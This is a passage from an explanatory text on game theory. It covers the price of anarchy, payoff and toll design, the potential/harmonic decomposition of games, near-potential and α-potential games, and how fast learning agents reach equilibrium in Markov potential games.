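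To test how much this depends on exact indifference, we can add a small fixed cost to using one's own resources. With a cost of 0.1, the bad equilibrium becomes strict, and the ratio is still 15/6.3, or about 2.4. But if the others each use their own resources with probability above 2.5%, a player gains by doing the same. With a cost of 1, this threshold rises to 25%, but the ratio falls to 15/9, or about 1.7. Large losses are therefore possible at a strict equilibrium, but in this game players who start elsewhere are unlikely to end up there.

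Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, find a similar trade-off in general. In any game that attains the worst-case ratio, every player is indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their part in the best profile. Let S be the total extra cost of these switches, with each player considered alone, as a share of the equilibrium cost. For affine costs, the earlier argument then gives a bound of

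(5/3) ÷ (2/3 + S),

which falls from 2.5 to about 2.2 if S is 10%. Hill and colleagues tighten bounds of this kind for some games and extend them to games with tolls.

But indifference doesn't always make an equilibrium unstable. Pigou's drivers are also indifferent at equilibrium, since both roads take an hour. If some of them move to the first road, the second becomes faster, so they gain by moving back. R is lowest at this equilibrium, so the objection to the 5/2 examples doesn't apply to the ratio of 4/3.

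Players who learn can also end up worse off than at any equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues consider two identical roads, each with delay xᵖ when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Splitting the traffic equally is both the equilibrium and the best plan. But if drivers using multiplicative weights react too strongly, almost all of them can switch from one road to the other each day. The average delay then approaches 1, which is 2ᵖ times the equilibrium delay of (½)ᵖ.

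The ratios also depend on costs that don't affect behaviour. If we add an unavoidable hour to every journey in Pigou's example, drivers choose as before, but the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 2 ÷ 1¾, or 8/7. The 5/2 bound requires that b is not negative, which rules out a cost such as 2x − 1, even though it is positive for one or more users. Without this condition, Piliouras and colleagues construct two-player games with one equilibrium where each player's cost is 1 and another where it is w, for any w above 1. Both equilibria are strict, so the large ratio doesn't depend on players being indifferent between choices. However, when players in these games learn by the replicator dynamics from a random start, their cost is on average at most twice the lowest possible.

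### Making welfare the potential

A designer who controls the payoffs can make welfare itself the potential. Let W be welfare, and pay player i

uᵢ(s) = W(s) − W(s with player i's strategy replaced by a fixed one).

The second term doesn't depend on what player i chooses, so W is an exact potential. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call this payment the Wonderful Life Utility, after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like without him. If the fixed strategy means staying out of the game, the payment is the marginal contribution rule, which Jason Marden and Adam Wierman study as a way to divide the value of shared resources.

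In the prisoner's dilemma, we can use defection as the fixed strategy. A cooperator then gets 12 − 9 = 3 if the other player cooperates and 9 − 2 = 7 if the other defects, while a defector always gets 0. Both players therefore cooperate.

Paying everyone W would also make W the potential, but players might struggle to learn from those payments. Suppose W is the sum of 100 people's contributions, each randomly +1 or −1. Someone who changes their contribution changes W by 2, while the other 99 contributions typically make it vary by about 10. Subtracting what W would be without that person removes that variation. Wolpert and Tumer report that in simulations of people choosing which night to go to a bar, their payments could lead to results orders of magnitude better than paying everyone W. They also found that using an average of a player's possible moves as the fixed strategy usually worked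 better than using absence.

To set these payments, the designer has to know W well enough to calculate what it would have been if one player had acted differently.

The payments may also exceed the amount available, as they did for Ann and Bob, or fall short of it. If Ann and Bob could each produce 10 alone and still only 10 together, both would receive nothing. The Shapley value divides exactly the amount available, but it pays players their marginal contributions to Hart and Mas-Colell's function H instead of to the worth. Gopalakrishnan (2013) proves more generally that every rule that guarantees a pure equilibrium pays weighted marginal contributions, though possibly to a function other than the one the designer cares about.

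### Tolls

A toll can charge drivers for the delay they cause others. On Pigou's second road, one more driver slows down the fraction x of drivers who use it, so the right toll is worth x hours. Travel time plus the toll is then 2x hours, which equals the first road's 1 hour when x = ½. The potential becomes x² + 1 − x, which is the average travel time, so the drivers settle at its minimum of ¾ hour.

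Drivers on the second road now spend half an hour travelling and pay a toll worth another half hour, so every driver still bears a cost of 1. Drivers benefit only if someone returns the money or spends it on something useful to them. The toll raises the equivalent of ¼ hour per driver, so returning it in equal shares lowers each driver's net cost to ¾. This calculation assumes all drivers value their time equally.

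For a whole number x of drivers, Hill and colleagues give the toll as

(x − 1) × (c(x) − c(x − 1)).

This is the extra delay that the last driver causes for the other x − 1. Adding the last driver's own delay, c(x), gives x × c(x) − (x − 1) × c(x − 1), the full increase in total delay. Rosenthal's sum of these increases is therefore the total delay. To calculate the extra delay, the operator of a road needs to know only its delay curve and how many drivers are on it, not where they are going.

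Even with such tolls, players can get stuck at a local maximum of welfare. Suppose two drivers each have their own road, with a delay in hours equal to the number of drivers on it. Each can also take the other's road plus a detour of 1.5 hours. If both take the detour, each travels for 2.5 hours. Either could return to their own road, which would then have two drivers, and save half an hour. But the toll there would be worth an hour, so neither returns. The toll has created an equilibrium with a total delay of 5 hours, compared with 2 hours if each driver used their own road.

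Making welfare the potential guarantees that the best profile is an equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that the other equilibria are good. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, designs payoffs to improve the worst equilibrium. For a class of problems in which agents share out resources, the thesis calculates the price of anarchy for any given payoff rule, then uses a linear program to find the rule with the best guarantee.

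## Games with only part of a potential, and games that change state

A designer can build a potential into a game, but most games have none. Random games almost never pass the closed-path test, and a congestion game can fail it just because costs differ between players. When a game has no potential, one function may still record most of the players' incentives, and many results about potential games then hold approximately.

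### Splitting a game into three parts

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, proved that every finite game is the sum of three simpler games:

- a nonstrategic part, in which no player can affect their own payoff
- a potential part, in which one function records all the payoff changes
- a harmonic part, in which the gains and losses available to players from any given profile add up to zero.

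The nonstrategic part is the easiest to find. For each combination of the other players' strategies, player i's payoff in this part is the average of i's original payoffs over all of i's own strategies. Subtracting the nonstrategic part from the game doesn't change any player's incentives.

For the potential part, we look for the function P whose changes come closest to the movers' payoff changes, meaning that the squared differences have the smallest possible sum. At every profile, this P satisfies

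sum of the changes in P = sum of the movers' payoff changes,

where both sums run over all unilateral changes from that profile. This gives one linear equation per profile, and together the equations determine P up to a constant. Geometrically, the calculation is a projection. The exact potential games form a flat subspace of the space of all games, and the method finds the point in it nearest to the given game. The harmonic part is whatever P can't account for.

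The game u₁ = 3s₁s₂, u₂ = s₁s₂ fails the closed-path test by 8. It has no nonstrategic part, because each player's payoff averages zero over their own two choices. Flipping both spins leaves the payoffs unchanged, so P depends only on whether the spins match. At (+, +), player 1 would lose 6 by switching and player 2 would lose 2. The two changes in P must therefore add up to −8, so each is −4, and P = 2s₁s₂. Subtracting P from each payoff leaves s₁s₂ for player 1 and −s₁s₂ for player 2, which is matching pennies.

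| Step | Mover's payoff change | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) → (−1, +1) | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| (−1, +1) → (−1, −1) | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) → (+1, −1) | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| (+1, −1) → (+1, +1) | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| **Sum** | **−8** | **0** | **−8** |

When we tried to build a potential for this game along a tree, the whole discrepancy of 8 appeared in the last step. The projection spreads it evenly over the four steps.

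The same split works for any Ising game with unequal couplings. The potential part contains the fields and the average of each pair's two couplings, (Jᵢⱼ + Jⱼᵢ)/2. The harmonic part contains half their difference, with opposite signs for the two players, so each pair also plays matching pennies. The usual energy formula gives only the potential part.

### What the harmonic part does

A harmonic game is a game with no potential part, such as matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors. At a pure equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategies. In a harmonic game the gains and losses from all possible switches add up to zero, so at a pure equilibrium every player must be indifferent among all their strategies. Almost no harmonic game has a pure equilibrium. But Candogan and colleagues show that every harmonic game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses all their strategies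 with equal probability.

If all players have the same number of strategies, the payoffs in the harmonic part of a game add up to zero at every profile. But a zero-sum game need not be harmonic, because it can have a potential part. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, the loser pays the winner 6 when rock beats scissors and 3 otherwise. In the harmonic part, every win is worth 4. The potential part gives each player an extra 1 for choosing rock and takes away 1 for choosing scissors, whatever the other player does.

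A harmonic part does not by itself make players cycle. In the game with couplings 3 and 1, both players want to match, so if they take turns improving, they stop at (+, +) or (−, −). This game also has a weighted potential. In general, suppose the potential part of a two-spin game without fields is a coordination game of strength a, and the harmonic part is matching pennies of strength b. The couplings are then a + b and a − b. Only if b is larger than a do they have opposite signs and the players cycle.

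With noise, the harmonic part does affect this game. Under log-linear learning with β = 1, player 2 makes most of the mistakes, and player 1 often follows before player 2 switches back. Play therefore drifts around the four profiles in one direction and completes a net circuit about every 69 revisions on average. In the matching pennies game that forms the harmonic part, a circuit takes about 10 or 11 revisions.

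The split also depends on the units in which players measure their payoffs. If we divide player 1's payoffs by 3, nobody's best replies change, but the couplings become equal and the harmonic part disappears.

The nonstrategic part still affects the players' welfare. Candogan and colleagues show that in a finite game with at least one pure equilibrium, changing only this part can make the Pareto optimal profiles exactly the pure equilibria.

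### Near-potential games

It might seem that a small change to the payoffs should have only a small effect on learning. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, give an example where this fails:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | t, 2 |

If t = 0.01, improving players always stop at (B, B), so the game has an ordinal potential. If t = −0.01, the row player leaves (B, B) for (A, B). The column player then switches to A, the row player to B, and the column player to B, which returns them to (B, B). They repeat this forever, and the column player gains 2 at the last step of each round. Being close to a game with an ordinal potential therefore doesn't guarantee that improving players will stop.

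Being close to an exact potential game is more useful. Let δ be the largest amount by which a player's payoff change from a unilateral move differs between two games. A game is a near-potential game if δ is small between it and some exact potential game. Finding the closest exact potential game is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve. In a 2×2 game, the smallest δ is a quarter of the absolute value of the sum around the loop. It is 2 for the game with couplings 3 and 1, and about 1 for both versions of the table above, so neither version is close to an exact potential game.

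Candogan and colleagues prove that if chance picks one player at a time and that player switches to a better or best reply, play eventually stays among profiles from which nobody can gain more than

δ × h,

where h is the number of profiles in the game.

The proof uses the closed-path test. After finitely many steps, play either stops at an equilibrium or moves forever among a set of profiles that it keeps revisiting. Suppose a player gains g by switching from one profile in such a set to another. Play can then return to where it started, completing a closed path of at most h steps. No mover loses on this path, so the movers' gains add up to at least g. In the potential game, the movers' payoff changes along the same path add up to zero. At each step, the mover's payoff change differs by at most δ between the two games, so g is at most δh.

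The bound grows with h because small differences can add up along a long cycle. On a cycle of N steps, N − 1 of the moves could each gain the mover almost nothing while lowering P by almost δ. The remaining move could then gain nearly Nδ. With ten players and two strategies each, h is 1,024, so even δ = 0.01 gives a bound of about 10, which is uninformative if payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Players can avoid this problem by ignoring small gains. If they move only when they gain more than δ, every move raises P, so they must eventually stop at a δ-equilibrium. A maximiser of P is also a δ-equilibrium, however many profiles the game has.

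The results for noisy choice also weaken as the game gets larger. For log-linear learning with precision β, Candogan and colleagues show that each profile's long-run share differs from its share in the nearby potential game by at most

(e^(2βδ(h − 1)) − 1) ÷ (e^(2βδ(h − 1)) + 1).

With four profiles, β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 3 percentage points. Since β multiplies δ, the bound becomes useless as the noise vanishes and β grows. For that case, a separate result shows that every stochastically stable profile has a potential within 4δ(h − 1) of the maximum.

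For fictitious play, the bound depends on the number of players M rather than the number of profiles. The frequencies approach a set of mixed profiles where the potential is at least its minimum over the Mδ-equilibria. If the game has finitely many equilibria and δ is small enough, the frequencies end up close to one equilibrium.

All these bounds, like the split, depend on the units of the players' payoffs. For better replies, best replies and fictitious play, one can first multiply each player's payoffs by a weight of at least 1 that brings the game closer to an exact potential game. In the game with couplings 3 and 1, multiplying player 2's payoffs by 3 reduces δ from 2 to 0. Rescaling doesn't work for log-linear learning, where the size of a loss determines how likely a mistake is.

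### Measuring how much of a game is potential

Bichler, Legacci and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, asked whether the split can predict learning in games that are far from any potential game. Their measure, potentialness, is

size of the potential part ÷ (size of the potential part + size of the harmonic part),

where the size of a part is the square root of the sum of its squared payoff changes over all unilateral changes. It is 1 for an exact potential game and 0 for a harmonic game. For couplings 3 and 1, the potential part has four changes of size 4 and the harmonic part has four of size 2. The sizes are 8 and 4, so potentialness is 2/3.

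One study generated a million random games for each of several combinations of player and strategy counts, up to ten players or 24 strategies, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Larger games had lower potentialness on average, and it varied less between games.

We can explain this by counting dimensions. With random payoffs and equal numbers of strategies, the squared size of each part is on average proportional to its number of dimensions. For ten players with two strategies each, the potential part has 1,023 dimensions and the harmonic part 4,097, so potentialness should be close to

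√1,023 ÷ (√1,023 + √4,097) ≈ 0.33.

For two players with 24 strategies each, the dimensions are 575 and 529, which gives about 0.51.

Bichler and colleagues ran their tests with the exponential version of multiplicative weights, with all players updating at once and a learning rate that fell slowly over time. Each run lasted up to 2,000 rounds. This rule can settle only at a strict equilibrium, one where every player would lose by switching, so they first checked how often such equilibria exist. Games with higher potentialness were more likely to have a strict equilibrium.

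They then ran the learning rule only on random games with a strict equilibrium. Play rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4 and mostly converged when it was above 0.6. The pattern was similar from random starting points. Games with similar potentialness still differed widely in how often play converged, so the score predicts average convergence better than it predicts convergence in a particular game.

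Potentialness also has the same problem with units. If the couplings are 100 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, potentialness falls from 0.67 to about 0.50, although best replies are the same in both games. One could rescale the payoffs before computing the score, as with δ, but this would change how quickly each player learns under multiplicative weights.

Potentialness also varied across auctions and contests. It was very low in all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. It was much higher in first-price and second-price auctions, where only the winner pays, and in contests where a player's chance of winning is their share of total spending. Learning converged in these games but not in the all-pay auction, which has no pure equilibrium when bidders know each other's values.

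Ewerhart showed that contests with unequal stakes lack even a generalised ordinal potential. So a game can contain improvement cycles and still be mostly a potential game.

Bichler and colleagues varied the harmonic part directly by mixing the potential and harmonic parts of each auction or contest in different proportions. In each case, learning began to converge at the level of potentialness where a strict equilibrium appeared. In these games, we can learn little from the potentialness score beyond whether a strict equilibrium exists.

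When each bidder's value in the all-pay auction was private and drawn at random from two or four possibilities, the game had a pure equilibrium and its potentialness rose substantially. A strategy in this version is a rule that gives a bid for each possible value, so this is a different and larger game.

### α-potential games

A game is an α-potential game if there is a function P such that

|Δuᵢ − ΔP| ≤ α at every unilateral change.

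For a finite game, this condition is the same as lying within δ = α of an exact potential game, but the definition also covers games with infinitely many strategies or with choices over time. If P is within ε of its highest value, no player can gain more than ε + α, by the argument Norde and Tijs used for exact potentials. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, state this guarantee as ε + 2α, but the tighter bound follows from the definition.

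Chen and Zhang also cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who proved that every dynamic game with finitely many states is an α-potential game for some α. Any game with bounded payoffs qualifies if we set P to zero everywhere and let α be the largest gain any player can make, but that choice guarantees only that nobody can gain more than the largest possible gain. Chen and Zhang argue that the framework avoids the computational difficulty of finding equilibria in general games, but maximising P can be hard even when α is zero, as in large Ising games. The framework is useful when α is small and P has a shape that makes it easy to maximise.

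Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, calculate a bound on α for players who move continuously over time. In one of their examples, each player sees only their own position and steers it while random shocks also move it. Player i's objective penalizes steering effort, missing a target at the end, and being far from others, with a weight ωᵢⱼ on the squared distance to player j.

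If ωᵢⱼ = ωⱼᵢ for every pair, the game has an exact potential, which counts the distance cost of each pair once, just as the Ising energy counts each coupling once. Otherwise, α is at most a constant times

the largest value, over all players i, of Σⱼ |ωᵢⱼ − ωⱼᵢ|.

If two vehicles put weights of 1 and 0.8 on their distance from each other, this sum is 0.2. If one vehicle follows the other and the leader doesn't care about the distance, the sum is 1. The constant depends on how far the players' positions can spread under their policies.

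### When choices change the state

A Markov game is played in rounds, and in each round the game is in some state. The players choose strategies, then receive payoffs that depend on the state and their choices. The probabilities of each possible next state also depend on both. A policy gives a player's probability of choosing each strategy in each state. A player's value is the expected total of their payoffs, usually with later payoffs discounted.

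A Markov potential game has a function Φ of all the players' policies such that, when one player changes policy, that player's value and Φ change by the same amount. This must hold for every starting state.

A game that changes state can lack a potential even if every state has an exact one. Suppose two players each show heads or tails and get nothing in that round. If the coins match, they move to a state where player 1 receives 1 and player 2 loses 1, whatever they do. If the coins differ, they move to a state where the payoffs are reversed. The game then ends. In each state, no player can affect their own payoff from that round, so a constant is an exact potential. But the whole game is matching pennies, which has no potential.

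In a one-round game, player i can ignore the externality term dᵢ because only the other players can change it. With several rounds, player i can influence future values of dᵢ by changing the state. The harm that others do to a player, which does not appear in the potential of a one-round game, can therefore affect that player's own incentives.

This can happen even if the players face the same game in every state. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma twice, with payoffs 7, 6, 1 and 0, and the state in round two records their choices in round one. Player 2 cooperates in round one. In round two, player 2 either copies player 1's earlier choice or defects regardless of it. Player 1 either cooperates or defects in round one, then defects in round two whatever happened before.

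| Change | Mover | Change in the mover's total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 starts to defect in round one, and player 2 copies | Player 1 | 13 → 8 |
| Player 2 changes from copying to always defecting | Player 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Player 1 returns to cooperating in round one | Player 1 | 8 → 7 |
| Player 2 returns to copying | Player 2 | 7 → 6 |

The changes around this loop add up to −7, so the repeated game has no exact potential, even though the number of defectors is an exact potential in each round. When player 2 copies player 1's previous move, player 1 loses player 2's cooperation in round two by defecting in round one.

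A game with a potential in every state is a Markov potential game if the players can't influence the state, as when it depends only on the weather. Φ is then the expected total of the separate potentials, discounted like the payoffs. A game whose players always receive the same payoff is also a Markov potential game, with Φ equal to their common value.

A Markov game can have a potential even when the game in one of its states doesn't. If two players play matching pennies for a dollar and the game then always moves to a state where the winner returns it, then without discounting, each player's total payoff is zero whatever they do.

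### How quickly learning agents reach equilibrium

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn policies from the rewards they receive. Under independent policy gradient, each agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own value fastest, without coordinating with the others. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that methods for a single learner may fail here because an agent faces a fixed decision problem only while the others keep their policies fixed, and the others are learning too.

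A Markov potential solves this problem because the slope of each agent's value with respect to its own policy equals the slope of Φ with respect to that policy. When all the agents take small gradient steps, together they take a gradient step on Φ, as the Cournot firms do with their exact potential.

If the game has finitely many states and play starts in each with positive probability, every flat point of Φ is a Nash equilibrium, even though an agent's value need not be a concave function of its policy. When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, and in such a problem a flat point is always an optimal policy. Each agent's policy at a flat point of Φ is therefore a best reply to the others.

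Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2021 that independent policy gradient converges to Nash equilibria in Markov potential games. With exact gradients, the agents come within ε of an equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Chen and Zhang report that Ding and colleagues (2022) then found bounds on the steps and samples needed that do not depend on the number of states, which matters when there are too many states to list.

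Convergence can be much faster in games with more structure. For the moving players described above, Plank and Zhang prove that if the distance weights are symmetric, independent policy gradient converges at a linear rate, meaning that each step shrinks the remaining error by at least a fixed factor. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of players.

If the weights aren't symmetric, the players converge at a linear rate to an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to the asymmetry. This version of the method must keep the policies within set limits, because the bound on α depends on how far the players' positions can spread. Both results also rely on a convex cost function, so the players can't get stuck at a poor local optimum, as they can in many potential games.

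Chen and Zhang study agents that can't experiment and have to learn from n records of past play. In each round, the situation is random and doesn't depend on the players' choices, so the whole game would have an exact potential if every situation had one. Each agent's objective includes a penalty for moving away from a known reference policy. Chen and Zhang prove that the remaining incentive to deviate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from an error due to α. The usual rate for learning games from records is 1/√n. Cutting the error tenfold at that rate takes about 100 times as much data, compared with about ten times as much at 1/n.

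The data need to cover situations in which any one agent departs from the reference policy while the others follow it, but not every joint departure. Checking whether the data are adequate doesn't require knowing the equilibrium. However, the agents approach an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, which may differ from those of the original game.
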